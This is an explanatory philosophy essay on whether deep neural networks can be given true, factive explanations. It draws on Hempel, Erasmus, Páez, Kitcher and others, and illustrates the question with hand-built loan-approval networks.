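# Whether deep neural networks and other complex computational methods can be given factive explanations

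## What is a factive explanation, and what is there to explain about a neural network?

A factive explanation is one whose statements are true, including its account of why something happened. Such an explanation is usually easy to give for a burst pipe or a late train. It is much harder to give for deep neural networks, the computer programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, which learn from examples and compute each output through a very long series of small sums. Anyone with access to a network's file can read every number in it, but Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that computer scientists who know all those numbers often still do not understand what the network does with them. Large computer simulations raise a similar problem because they contain more steps than a person could follow in reasonable time.

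Banks, hospitals and courts use software of this kind, and the people it affects want to know why it gave the answer it did. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm. Computer scientists have developed many techniques for producing such explanations, known as explainable AI, or XAI. Philosophers disagree about whether any of the results can be both explanations and true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that for many networks nobody can meet the requirement that an explanation be true. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) answer that the familiar philosophical accounts of explanation fit networks as well as they fit anything else in science.

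### The requirement of truth

The basic vocabulary comes from the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). Their *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* divides an explanation into the explanandum, a sentence describing what needs explaining, and the explanans, the sentences offered to account for it. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops a little and then climbs. The explanans lists some conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and some general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the column rises. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) later let "explanandum" also stand for the phenomenon itself. This looser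 usage is convenient for networks, because the explanandum can simply be that a network refused a certain loan.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must include at least one general law that the derivation needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation. Its sentences must also be true, a requirement philosophers now call the factivity condition.

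Hempel and Oppenheim considered weakening that last condition so that the explanans would need only strong support from the available evidence, but they rejected the idea. Suppose scientists accept an account on good evidence and later evidence refutes it. Under the weaker condition, the account was a correct explanation until it was refuted. Hempel and Oppenheim thought instead that it had looked probable but "had never been" a correct explanation. Whether an explanation is factive therefore does not depend on how well anyone has tested it. A bank may have excellent grounds for its account of why its software refused a customer, but the account may still be false and so fail to explain the refusal.

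Páez gives the usual reason for requiring explanations to be true. Without this requirement, Ptolemy's astronomy would explain the motions of the planets, and phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things give off, would explain fire. The statement being explained, called the explanandum, must also be true, since nobody can explain why a network refused a loan that it granted. Some philosophers hold that explanation relates events rather than sentences, so for them both the explaining event and the event it explains must have occurred.

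Few philosophers still defend Hempel's wider theory. More still accept the factivity condition, although some hold that models known to be false can give understanding. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) states the strictest version of the condition, that explanations must be entirely true. This leaves open which of the claims a person makes in explaining something have to be true.

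### Facts, dependence and omission

Suppose a bank asks three yes/no questions of everyone who wants a loan:

- a: does the applicant have a steady income?
- b: does the applicant own a home?
- c: does the applicant have a guarantor?

It approves the loan if a holds and at least one of b and c holds, and otherwise refuses. Vera has a steady income but neither a home nor a guarantor, so the bank refuses her. Tomas owns a home but has no steady income and no guarantor, so the bank refuses him too.

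Vera has a steady income, so if a loan officer tells her that the cause was her lack of one, the officer has got a fact wrong. Errors of this sort are the easiest to catch, because Vera can check the statement against her own life.

Now suppose the officer tells Tomas that the bank refused him because he has no guarantor. He has no guarantor, but the bank would have refused him even with one, since he would still lack a steady income. The officer has stated a true fact about Tomas but is wrong that it explains the refusal. Philosophers have collected many such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* contains the best known. In one, someone reasons that all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, that John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and that he therefore fails to get pregnant. The premises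 are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. In another, someone correctly calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high.

Cases like these seriously weakened Hempel's model, because they arguably satisfy all of its conditions. They also show that a factive explanation needs more than a list of true sentences. Anyone who offers the sentences as an explanation also claims that the outcome depended on what they describe, and that claim has to be true too. Philosophers have long disputed whether this dependence consists in causes, laws, statistical relations or something else. For the bank, a simple test is enough for most purposes. A factor made a difference if changing it alone would have changed the decision. But when an applicant answers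 no to all three questions and is refused, changing any single answer would still leave a refusal, and it would be odd to conclude that nothing about the applicant mattered. Anyone who uses the test therefore has to say what they are holding fixed.

The last way an explanation can go wrong is by omission. Suppose the officer tells Vera that the bank refused her because she does not own a home. The fact is correct, and so is the dependence, since she would have got the loan if she had owned one. But if Vera thinks this is the full explanation, she will believe she has to buy a home, when a guarantor would have been enough. Whether the officer has told her anything false depends on whether the officer claimed, or let her believe, that nothing else was relevant.

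Philosophers have set different standards for how complete an explanation must be. Wesley Salmon's statistical theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, required an explanation to include all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. Hempel and Oppenheim discussed explanations that fall well short of that, such as the remark that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. They called such explanations incomplete and thought that one could sometimes fill in the missing laws and conditions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes a practical difficulty with explanations simplified for lay people. A simplified explanation can mislead if the expert does not say where it departs from the full one, but saying so may overwhelm the listener with the detail it was meant to leave out.

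It seems sensible to say that an explanation can be factive without being complete. "Partly because she does not own a home" can be true even if there were other reasons. But an explanation that falsely claims to be complete is not factive, and it is easy to make that claim about a network by accident, because any account short enough to read leaves out nearly everything that happened inside.

### Prediction, justification and understanding

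Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explaining and predicting an event have the same logical form, because both derive it from laws and conditions. The difference is whether we already know the event occurred when we derive it. On their view, any fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The flagpole example shows that a good prediction need not be an explanation, since the flagpole's shadow lets us infer its height without explaining it. Similarly, a clerk who notices that the bank turns down nearly everyone from a certain postcode can forecast refusals quite well, even though the bank's rule doesn't use postcodes.

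A forecast can also come with no reasons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a network's outputs "explanationless predictions" when we treat the network purely as a device with inputs and outputs, and compares them to an oracle's pronouncements. We might have reason to believe the oracle because it has been right before, but that reason doesn't come from anything it tells us about the subject.

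Justification is easy to confuse with explanation because we ask for both with the word "why". A person the bank has turned down may want to know what justified the refusal. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the European right to an explanation is mainly about justification, though they add that nobody can give the reasons for a decision without explaining it to some extent. Still, a sound justification can be a false explanation. Suppose a fault made the bank's software refuse every application on a certain day. The bank could justify turning Tomas down by pointing out that he has no steady income and that its rule therefore excludes him, but he was refused that day because of the fault.

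Philosophers disagree about whether something must be understandable to count as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues hold that understanding requires an explanation plus something in the person who receives it, so a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as pupils often do. On their view, making an explanation more complicated makes it harder to understand but no less an explanation. Räz thinks that an explanation needs both a basis in fact and the capacity to be grasped, at least by trained people, and that something which lacks either one to a sufficient degree is no longer an explanation. He also thinks that the two requirements are in tension. Someone who agrees with Räz will therefore see a network's size as the main obstacle to explaining it, while someone who agrees with Erasmus and colleagues will see it as irrelevant.

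The word "explanation" is also ambiguous in a way that can make the whole question look trivial. It can mean something a person states, which philosophers call an explanatory text, or the causes themselves. The philosopher Carl Craver has defended the second usage. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) quotes his view that explanations "are not texts" but things and facts in the world, and contrasts it with the view that explanations are representations. In Craver's sense every network output has an explanation, because something produced it. But causes are neither true nor false, so the question of whether an explanation is factive only makes sense for texts. Erasmus and colleagues recognize that Craver's usage would make it easy to defend their claim that networks are explainable, but they don't rely on it, because people who call for explainable AI want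 something that somebody can state. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, their opponent Páez agrees that the claim is trivial if it is about causes, but holds that it is false if it is about true explanatory texts.

### What a deep neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small ones. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a loan form, and returns one or more numbers, which users read as an answer.

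The small functions are called units. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more fixed number called a bias. It then passes the total through a simple curve or bend. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias d, the unit's output is

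ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + d).

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the original numbers, each later layer works on what earlier layers have produced, and the output layer gives the result. The layers in between are called hidden, but anyone who has the file can inspect them. A network with many layers is called deep. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue density.

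Without the bend, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, in which each input's contribution is independent of the others. With the bend, as Páez explains, the effect of changing one input can depend on the values of all the rest. The bank's rule also works this way, since a guarantor would have helped Vera but not Tomas. No plain weighted sum of a, b and c can reproduce the rule with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The sum must be 0 when all three inputs are 0, so the bias must be 0. It must also be 0 when only one input is 1, so every weight must be 0, and the result would be a refusal for every applicant.

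Engineers set the weights of a large network through training rather than by hand. In the standard procedure, called supervised learning, they collect examples with correct answers, run the examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this many times, then test the network on examples they had set aside. The developers of the mammogram system used 41,479 images for training and 8,977 for testing, and in the test it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across the four categories. A network generalises if it does well on examples it was not trained on. Large language models learn by predicting pieces of text and need no hand-labelled answers, but training adjusts their weights too.

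Once training ends, researchers can read each weight exactly, rerun any computation, and change any number in the middle of it to see what follows, which is more access than any biologist has to a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that this complete low-level knowledge still does not readily lead to knowledge of how the network does its task.

### What there is to explain

"Explaining a neural network" can mean answering any of several questions, and a true answer to one may be irrelevant to another.

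The most familiar thing to explain about a neural network is a single output, such as its refusal of Vera. Räz points out that asking why it refused her is a very broad question without a contrast. Vera may be asking why she was refused rather than approved, in which case the answer concerns what she would have had to change. She may also be asking why the bank used this network rather than another that would have approved her. The first question takes the network for granted, but the network may be what she should challenge.

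A regulator is more likely to ask about the whole input-output function, that is, about whom the network would approve and whom it would refuse. A full answer would include what would have happened to any given applicant with different details. The theories of explanation that philosophers usually apply to networks fit this explanandum badly. Páez notes that they were made for particular events, whereas a network's function covers indefinitely many inputs and is more like a law of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not say how laws are explained, and Páez thinks matters have not improved since.

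Machine learning researchers also ask a more general question, which is why trained networks generalise at all. Many networks have so many adjustable weights relative to their training examples that one would expect them to fit those examples and fail on anything new, but mostly they do not fail. Räz finds several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the lack of adequate explanations for deep learning's successes has led many to regard the field as "alchemy", but it credits mathematical results with partly explaining why networks do better with more data. This question is about a pattern across a whole class of networks, and the answer will probably be mathematical or statistical. Even if entirely true, it might not explain anything about Vera's loan.

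Scientists often don't care about any of these things for their own sake. A medical researcher who trains a network to predict a disease wants to learn about the disease. Oh distinguishes understanding the model from understanding the phenomenon, and Oh and Jin (2026) build on this distinction in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. A reliable model with a faithful explanation may still work differently from the phenomenon. Suppose a bank trained a network to predict who will repay, and the network came to rely heavily on home ownership. It could be true that the network relied on home ownership but false that owning a home makes people repay. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart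 (2025) sets out to resolve a dispute over whether networks can give any understanding of the world.

### Two loan networks

We can also distinguish the function a network computes from how the network computes it. The bank's rule is small enough to show this distinction completely. The two networks below, with weights set by hand, take inputs a, b and c (1 for yes, 0 for no) and output y (1 for approve, 0 for refuse).

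Network A has two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(b + c)
- h2 = ReLU(b + c − 1)
- y = ReLU(a + h1 − h2 − 1)

The unit h1 counts one for a home and one for a guarantor, and h2 gives any excess of that count over one. Subtracting h2 from h1 leaves 1 if the applicant has at least one of them and 0 if the applicant has neither. The output unit adds a to this and subtracts 1, so the result is 1 only if the applicant also has the income.

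Network B has three hidden units, which we can call g1, g2 and g3:

- g1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- g2 = ReLU(a + c − 1)
- g3 = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)
- y = g1 + g2 − g3

Here g1 is 1 for an applicant with both an income and a home, and g2 is 1 for an applicant with both an income and a guarantor. Someone with all three would score 2, but subtracting g3, which is 1 only in that case, reduces the score to 1.

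Three yes/no questions allow eight kinds of applicant, and the table gives the value of every unit for each.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | y in A | g1 | g2 | g3 | y in B | Bank's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
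| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The two output columns agree in every row, and both match the bank's rule. (The networks can give different outputs, but only for inputs that no applicant can supply. With a = 2 and b = c = 0, A gives 1 and B gives 2.) So the decision depends on the applicant's three answers in the same way in both networks. Either network would have approved Vera's loan if she had had a home or a guarantor.

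A claim about the steps in between can be true of A but not of B. Take the claim that the network first works out whether the applicant has a home or a guarantor, and then checks for an income. This is a fair description of A. For Tomas, in the third row, h1 − h2 is 1 because he owns a home, and the missing income then brings the output down to 0. In B, all three hidden units are 0 for Tomas, as they are for every applicant without a steady income, so nothing past the input layer reflects his home. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the claim behaviourally faithful to both networks, since a procedure that followed it would give the right output in all eight rows. They would call it explanatorily faithful only to A, where the steps match as well, a difference that sending in more loan applications could not reveal.

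## Is a complete list of a network's weights already a true explanation?

Anyone with the file for network A can work out on paper why the network approved or refused a given applicant. The file for a large network allows the same calculation, with millions of numbers instead of a handful. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that such networks are already explainable, because the input, the weights and the arithmetic together are an explanation. They consider it a separate problem that few people could understand this explanation.

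They were responding to a common belief in machine learning that more accurate systems are less explainable. Hard problems need complicated networks, and people assume that complicated networks are harder to explain. If doctors should trust only what they can explain, this belief has the odd consequence that making a medical system more accurate can make it less worthy of trust.

### The indefeasibility thesis

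Erasmus and colleagues' central claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. To defend it, they examine what makes something an explanation according to several philosophical theories, and check whether that depends on its size.

Their example for Hempel's deductive theory is a steel ball that moves across a table towards a magnet. We can explain this with the law that magnets attract iron and steel and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace the law with several more detailed ones about magnetic force and motion, and add the starting distance and the friction of the table. This version would be longer and harder to understand, but if the short one was an explanation, so is this one, because the movement still follows from laws and facts.

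Some changes to an explanation damage it. Philosophers have long discussed a sample of "hexed" salt, which dissolves in water after someone casts a spell on it. Erasmus and colleagues say that adding the spell to a good explanation of the dissolving makes it worse, but it is still an explanation. If we replace the law that all salt dissolves with the claim that only hexed salt does, we no longer have an explanation, because the claim is false. They add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way the spell is.

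That last point is doubtful for single outputs. When Tomas applies to a bank that runs network B, all three hidden units are 0. The output unit multiplies each of those zeros by a weight, so B would have refused him whatever those three weights were. A full list of B's weights therefore includes three numbers that were as irrelevant to his refusal as the spell was to the salt. The list is still true, but anyone who offers it as the reason for the refusal has to avoid implying that everything on it mattered.

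### Deducing an output

Erasmus and colleagues apply four theories to the mammogram classifier, which researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built using a standard design called ResNet-18. Seventeen layers pass small filters over the image, and a final layer combines the results into a score for each category of breast tissue. The developers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. In testing, the system agreed with experts 77% of the time on the category and 87% of the time on whether the tissue was dense. In later use at the hospital, the figures were 90% and 94%.

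The first theory is Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model. To explain why the classifier put an image in a certain category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the image's pixel values, the network's layout, every weight, and the rule that the system chooses the most probable category. The category then follows from these premises by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value as a premise, but it is best left out because the category would follow from it even without the weights as premises.

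The same deduction for network A is short enough to write in full. Take an applicant who answered yes to all three questions. The general premises hold for every applicant:

1. h1 = ReLU(b + c)
2. h2 = ReLU(b + c − 1)
3. y = ReLU(a + h1 − h2 − 1)
4. The bank approves an applicant if y is 1, and otherwise refuses.

The particular premise is that this applicant has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1. It follows that

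- h1 = ReLU(2) = 2
- h2 = ReLU(1) = 1
- y = ReLU(1 + 2 − 1 − 1) = ReLU(1) = 1

and so the bank approves the loan.

Every premise is true of network A, and the conclusion follows. For network B, we would instead deduce that g1 = g2 = g3 = 1, and so y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A loan officer who gave A's deduction at a bank that uses B would reach the right conclusion from false premises.

But a deduction with true premises can still fail to explain, as the flagpole and its shadow showed. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), a survey of theories of explanation, attributes this to the fact that explanations run in only one direction, which deduction alone does not determine. The same problem arises for network A. A never approves anyone without a steady income, so we can deduce that this applicant has one from the four general premises, the fact that all answers are yes or no, and the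 fact that the bank approved her. But the approval does not explain why she has an income. So if the forward deduction explains the approval, it must do so because of something besides its validity.

### The other three models

Hempel's inductive-statistical model covers events that no law makes certain. A doctor might explain a patient's breast cancer by saying that she has a mutated BRCA1 gene, which makes the disease more likely. Added complexity is more of a problem for this model, because a new fact can change the probability. Suppose the doctor learns something else about the patient that made cancer unlikely after all. Erasmus and colleagues say that the doctor's argument is then a less successful explanation but still an explanation. Páez points out that Hempel required the probability to be very high. If Hempel was right, adding a true fact can turn an explanation into a non-explanation,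 and the indefeasibility thesis fails for statistical arguments.

When Erasmus and colleagues apply this model to the classifier, they also change what is being explained to the system's accuracy, with details of the training process serving as statistical laws and the training data as particular facts. Páez objects that Hempel meant to explain individual events, and that nobody has shown how details of a training process could be statistical laws. One could cite the system's reliability instead, but he thinks this is empty, because if we already know that a program reliably recognises cats, we learn nothing more from being told that it will probably recognise the next one. These objections seem right, and the published figures raise another. The same trained network agreed with experts 77% of the time in one setting and 90% in another. Its training was the same, so an explanation of the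 two figures would have to mention something about the settings.

The third theory is Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model. Salmon thought we explain an event by showing how it fits into the world's network of causal processes and interactions. A causal process, such as a sound wave crossing a room, can carry a mark continuously from one place to another. A causal interaction happens when processes meet and change each other, as when two opposite sound waves cancel out. Erasmus and colleagues treat the work of each layer as a causal process and the signals between units as causal interactions.

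Their fourth theory comes from the new mechanists, philosophers who explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that regularly produce it and what those parts do. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, by describing what ribosomes, messenger RNA and other parts do. Erasmus and colleagues treat the classifier's units and layers as parts that receive and send signals. The mechanism starts with an image and ends with a category. One could also describe the system more coarsely, by its inputs and outputs alone, or more finely, by its electronic circuits. Erasmus and colleagues prefer the middle level because, they argue, scientists in every field stop at some level they treat as basic. They also think a network is in some ways easier to explain than a brain, since artificial neurons have no chemistry to describe.

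### Páez's dilemma

As mentioned earlier, Páez replies that the claim is trivial if it is about causes and false if it is about texts. Erasmus and colleagues mean texts, so they have to show that a true one is available. Páez gives several reasons, some stronger than others, for thinking that none is.

Páez first argues that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel held that a statement cannot be a law if it is equivalent to a finite list of statements about particular things, and a description of a trained network seems to be such a list (one weight is 0.3, another is −1.1, and so on). Páez adds that a trained network is a custom-made device for a single task. He is right about the weights. Network A's seven weights and three biases are facts about one network, much as the position of a magnet is a fact about one table.

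But the deduction does not need the weights to be laws. We can list them as particular facts, next to the applicant's answers. The general premise is then the rule for a unit, which applies to every unit of this kind in every network. One might still object that this rule is a definition, not a law of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted premises that experiments could test, so they might have asked for a law about how computers of a certain construction behave. Páez also likens a network's function to a law of nature. The two remarks are compatible if the weights are a finite list and the function they determine is general, but then the deduction does not lack generality.

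This objection is about what type of text the list is, and it gives no reason to think that any sentence in the list is false. Páez himself remarks that philosophers now regard Hempel's models as museum pieces, so it would not matter much if the list didn't fit them exactly.

Páez made a different point in 2019, when he wrote that many deep networks are random. If the same weights and input could produce different outputs, we could not deduce the output from them. However, the randomness he described mostly enters while engineers choose data and train the network. It affects the final weights, which are fixed by the time Vera applies for a loan. Páez's later chapter accepts that a trained network does not behave randomly. Some systems do draw random numbers each time they produce an output, as most chatbots do when they choose words. To deduce one of those outputs, we would have to include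 the random numbers in our premises.

### Who can check the weights?

Páez also argues that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights there or tell whether a text about them is true. As a general claim, this is wrong. A computer needs the weights to calculate the network's output, so whoever runs the network must have them in a file. The weights may be very hard to interpret, and Páez has a separate argument about that, but one can copy them correctly without knowing what they do.

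The claim is often true of outsiders. Vera cannot look at the bank's file, and companies that sell access to a network over the internet often keep its weights secret, so customers have to take the company's word for what it runs. That is a serious practical problem, but a court or a regulator could solve it by ordering the company to hand over the file.

Whether a description is true is a separate question from whether anyone can verify it, as Hempel and Oppenheim held. If the bank gave Vera an accurate list of weights, the list would be true even though she could not check it. Páez grants that a true description of the network exists, but he assigns it to what the philosopher Karl Popper called World 3, the realm of theories, proofs and other contents of thought, where it is "forever inaccessible to human subjects". For most networks, however, that description is stored on a disk, where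 at least some people can access it.

The disk must hold the weights the network had when the bank refused Vera. If the bank has since retrained the network and kept no copy of the old weights, the new file would not explain her refusal, and perhaps nobody could now supply the list that would. The bank would also need a record of the numbers the network received, since a clerk or another program might have changed her answers before they reached it.

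### Why it matters little that data cannot identify the weights

Páez gives another argument that nobody can tell which weights produced an output. He quotes a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who call a model identifiable if enough training data could rule out every setting of its parameters except one. Neural networks usually aren't identifiable. If we swapped h1 and h2 in network A, along with the weights that the output unit gives them, the network would compute the same function. The number of ways to order a layer of 100 different units has 158 digits, and no set of examples could favour one ordering over the rest.

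Reordering is fairly harmless because the network still performs the same steps. Networks A and B are more troublesome because their steps differ, and we could not determine from any collection of loan decisions which one the bank uses. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the equivalent models produced a given output, and therefore that nobody can give a true account of how it came about.

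But identifiability concerns what we can learn from data, and the bank does not have to infer its network's weights. It can open the file and see whether the network has two hidden units or three.

The problem is real for people who have only the network's decisions. A regulator who submitted every possible application could truthfully say which answers a decision depended on, but not what steps the network took to reach it. This gives no reason to doubt that a list of weights copied from the network's file is true.

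### Is computation causal?

Páez's remaining objection is to the causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts. He argues that a neural network is a mathematical object, and that the numbers passing between its units are not physical marks of the kind Salmon had in mind. Talk of signals and neurons is an analogy, so it is not literally true. The new mechanists identify the parts of a mechanism by their physical properties and locations, so he thinks a network has no mechanism either. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but he sees no way to match them with the network's mathematical operations. He also cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program may use different physical elements of the machine.

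Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, partly accepts this. Software is abstract, on his view, because one program can run on many machines and a machine can fail to run it correctly. A trained network is abstract in the same way, so strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything, and Salmon's theory does not apply to it directly. But its output still depends on its inputs and weights, in the sense that different ones could have produced a different output. Buijsman thinks this dependence is enough for explanation. He builds on James Woodward, who holds that we explain something by showing how it would have been different if other things had been different. Woodward's theory was originally about causes, but Buijsman follows several philosophers who extend it to other kinds of dependence.

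His examples include the training of networks as well as their outputs. Some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced this to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. When developers made the data more representative, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. The composition of the data explains the gap because the size of the gap depends on it.

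Most "what if" questions about a network are about the same function with a different input. For example, the table already contains the answer to whether the bank would have approved Vera if she had had a guarantor. "What if" questions about mathematical truths are harder to make sense of, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Some philosophers deal with these by allowing comparisons with impossible worlds, in which mathematical truths are false.

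*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further and treats explanations of computations as a kind of causal explanation. It uses an interventionist view of causes, also from Woodward, on which we explain an outcome by finding what made a difference to it. Such an explanation should let us work out what would have happened under different conditions and, at least in principle, give us some control over the outcome. It doesn't have to describe a physical process such as a collision or the transmission of a mark. The computational model specifies which causal structure in the machine is relevant, which the paper illustrates using a simple circuit with four binary inputs.

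Network A fits this view well. When a computer runs it for an applicant who answered yes three times, part of the machine's memory stores the value of h1, which is 2. If an engineer changed that value to 0 just before the last step, the output unit would receive 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 and return 0, and the bank would refuse the loan. Both the engineer's change and its effect are physical. If we call the altered item "h1" and leave out the voltages, we omit some detail but say nothing false.

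This also weakens the points about hardware. Each run stores h1 somewhere, but the place may differ between runs, which is a good reason to describe the cause as the value of h1 and not as the state of a certain memory cell. Engineers also design chips so that certain voltages stand for certain numbers, which makes it hard to accept that nobody can match physical states with mathematical operations.

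The interventionist view seems to answer the objection, and Buijsman's version does so even for people who prefer not to call networks causal. The two differ mainly over what happens when a machine breaks down. If a memory fault makes the bank's computer refuse an applicant with three yeses, the abstract network A still gives 1 for that input. So an explanation of an actual decision also needs the premise that the machine calculated correctly, which is not in the file of weights. That premise is usually true, but people need grounds for accepting it.

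Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because he claimed that his explanations are deeper or more satisfying than the traditional kinds, and they did not want such virtues to affect whether something is explainable. Páez finds the choice puzzling, because he thinks this sort of theory suits networks better than the four they picked. Erasmus and colleagues could probably have adopted Woodward's test for what explains what without his ranking of explanations. With it, they could have identified which of two facts explains the other, which deduction alone cannot do. Taking away the applicant's income would change the bank's decision, but changing the decision would not change the income.

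The theory would also have made the list of weights look less like a finished explanation. The deduction for the applicant with three yeses mentions her income, her home and her guarantor without distinguishing between them. It does not state that the bank would have refused her without the income but approved her without the home or without the guarantor. The weights determine what the bank would have decided if her answers had been different, but a list of them does not state those decisions, so we have to repeat the calculation with different answers to find them out.

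For network A this hardly matters, because eight calculations cover every possible input. But there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures made of just 100 black or white dots, and many more possible mammograms. This won't trouble someone who thinks an explanation only needs true premises from which the outcome follows. Anyone who thinks it must tell us what made the difference will see the weights as material from which we still have to extract an explanation. Whether people must be able to understand that explanation is a separate question.

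### Explanation as unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the indefeasibility thesis holds on all four theories, but points out that it fails on a fifth, the unificationist theory of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher. On this theory, scientists explain things by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a set of sentences with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. Kitcher's example of such a sentence is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A stands for the name of a gene variant. Newton's laws supply patterns that we can fill with masses, positions and velocities to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the rise of the tides.

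In Kitcher's version, patterns unify better when they lead to a wider range of conclusions, when there are fewer of them, and when the instructions for filling them in are stricter. Strictness matters because a very loose pattern, such as a bare rule of logic, would fit almost any argument and explain nothing. Prasetya finds that the mammogram classifier does well on strictness, since only pixel values can go into the blanks. But it classifies only images of breast tissue, and the derivation needs a separate premise for each of an enormous number of weights. Joining these premises with "and" into one long sentence would reduce their number only in name. Explanation is a matter of degree in Kitcher's theory, with no sharp boundary, but Prasetya thinks this derivation clearly unifies too little to count as one.

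This challenges the line that Erasmus and colleagues draw between explanation and understanding, because unificationists think that having to accept fewer basic facts is an objective improvement. On their view, having more premises makes the explanation itself worse, even if every premise is true.

Prasetya leaves one solution open, which is to derive the weights from a smaller set of principles. Training does not provide such a set for the mammogram classifier, even though the program that trains a network is short. The program determines the final weights only in combination with the examples, the starting weights and any random choices, and the examples include tens of thousands of images, each made up of a great many pixels. A derivation from all of this would have more premises than the list of weights it replaced.

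Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that a long description of one network may unify very little, but argue that it is still an explanation. Kitcher held that all explanation is in a sense deductive, and Prasetya has granted that complexity does not harm deductive explanations. A more complicated derivation may not belong to the set that best unifies our beliefs, but it will belong to another that unifies them less well, and Erasmus and Brunet think this is enough to make it an explanation.

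Kitcher probably could not agree. He hoped to use unification to exclude derivations such as that of a flagpole's height from its shadow, arguing that a set of derivations containing them unifies our beliefs less well than one without them. If derivations from less unifying sets also count as explanations, then so does the flagpole derivation, and his theory no longer serves one of its main purposes.

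Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a virtue of whole theories and that Prasetya was wrong to look for it in a single network. AI research does have recurring patterns. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error, applies to many kinds of network, and the ResNet-18 design can sort both ImageNet pictures into about 1,000 categories and mammograms into four. This is a better reply, but it changes what is being explained. Gradient descent and the ResNet design may help to explain why networks of this type can learn to classify images. We would still need the hospital system's own weights to derive the category it gave to one woman's mammogram, and those weights are the premises Prasetya objected to.

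## Is there a true explanation short enough for a person to grasp?

Someone who worked through all the mammogram classifier's arithmetic for one image might still not know what in the image led to its category. Erasmus and colleagues would say this person has an explanation and lacks only understanding. Most people who ask for an explanation of a network want one that is both true and possible to follow, and it isn't obvious that such an explanation exists for a large network.

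### What makes a network opaque

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know everything about it that bears on whether its results support a claim. Kathleen Creel later separated three things people may not know about a computer system: the algorithm it follows, how the code implements that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the code at a particular time. If a bug in the bank's software swapped two of Vera's answers, the problem would be in the code, while a memory fault on the day she applied would be a problem with the run. The code that runs a deep network is usually short, and programmers can read it, but they mostly cannot follow the algorithm that training has left in the weights.

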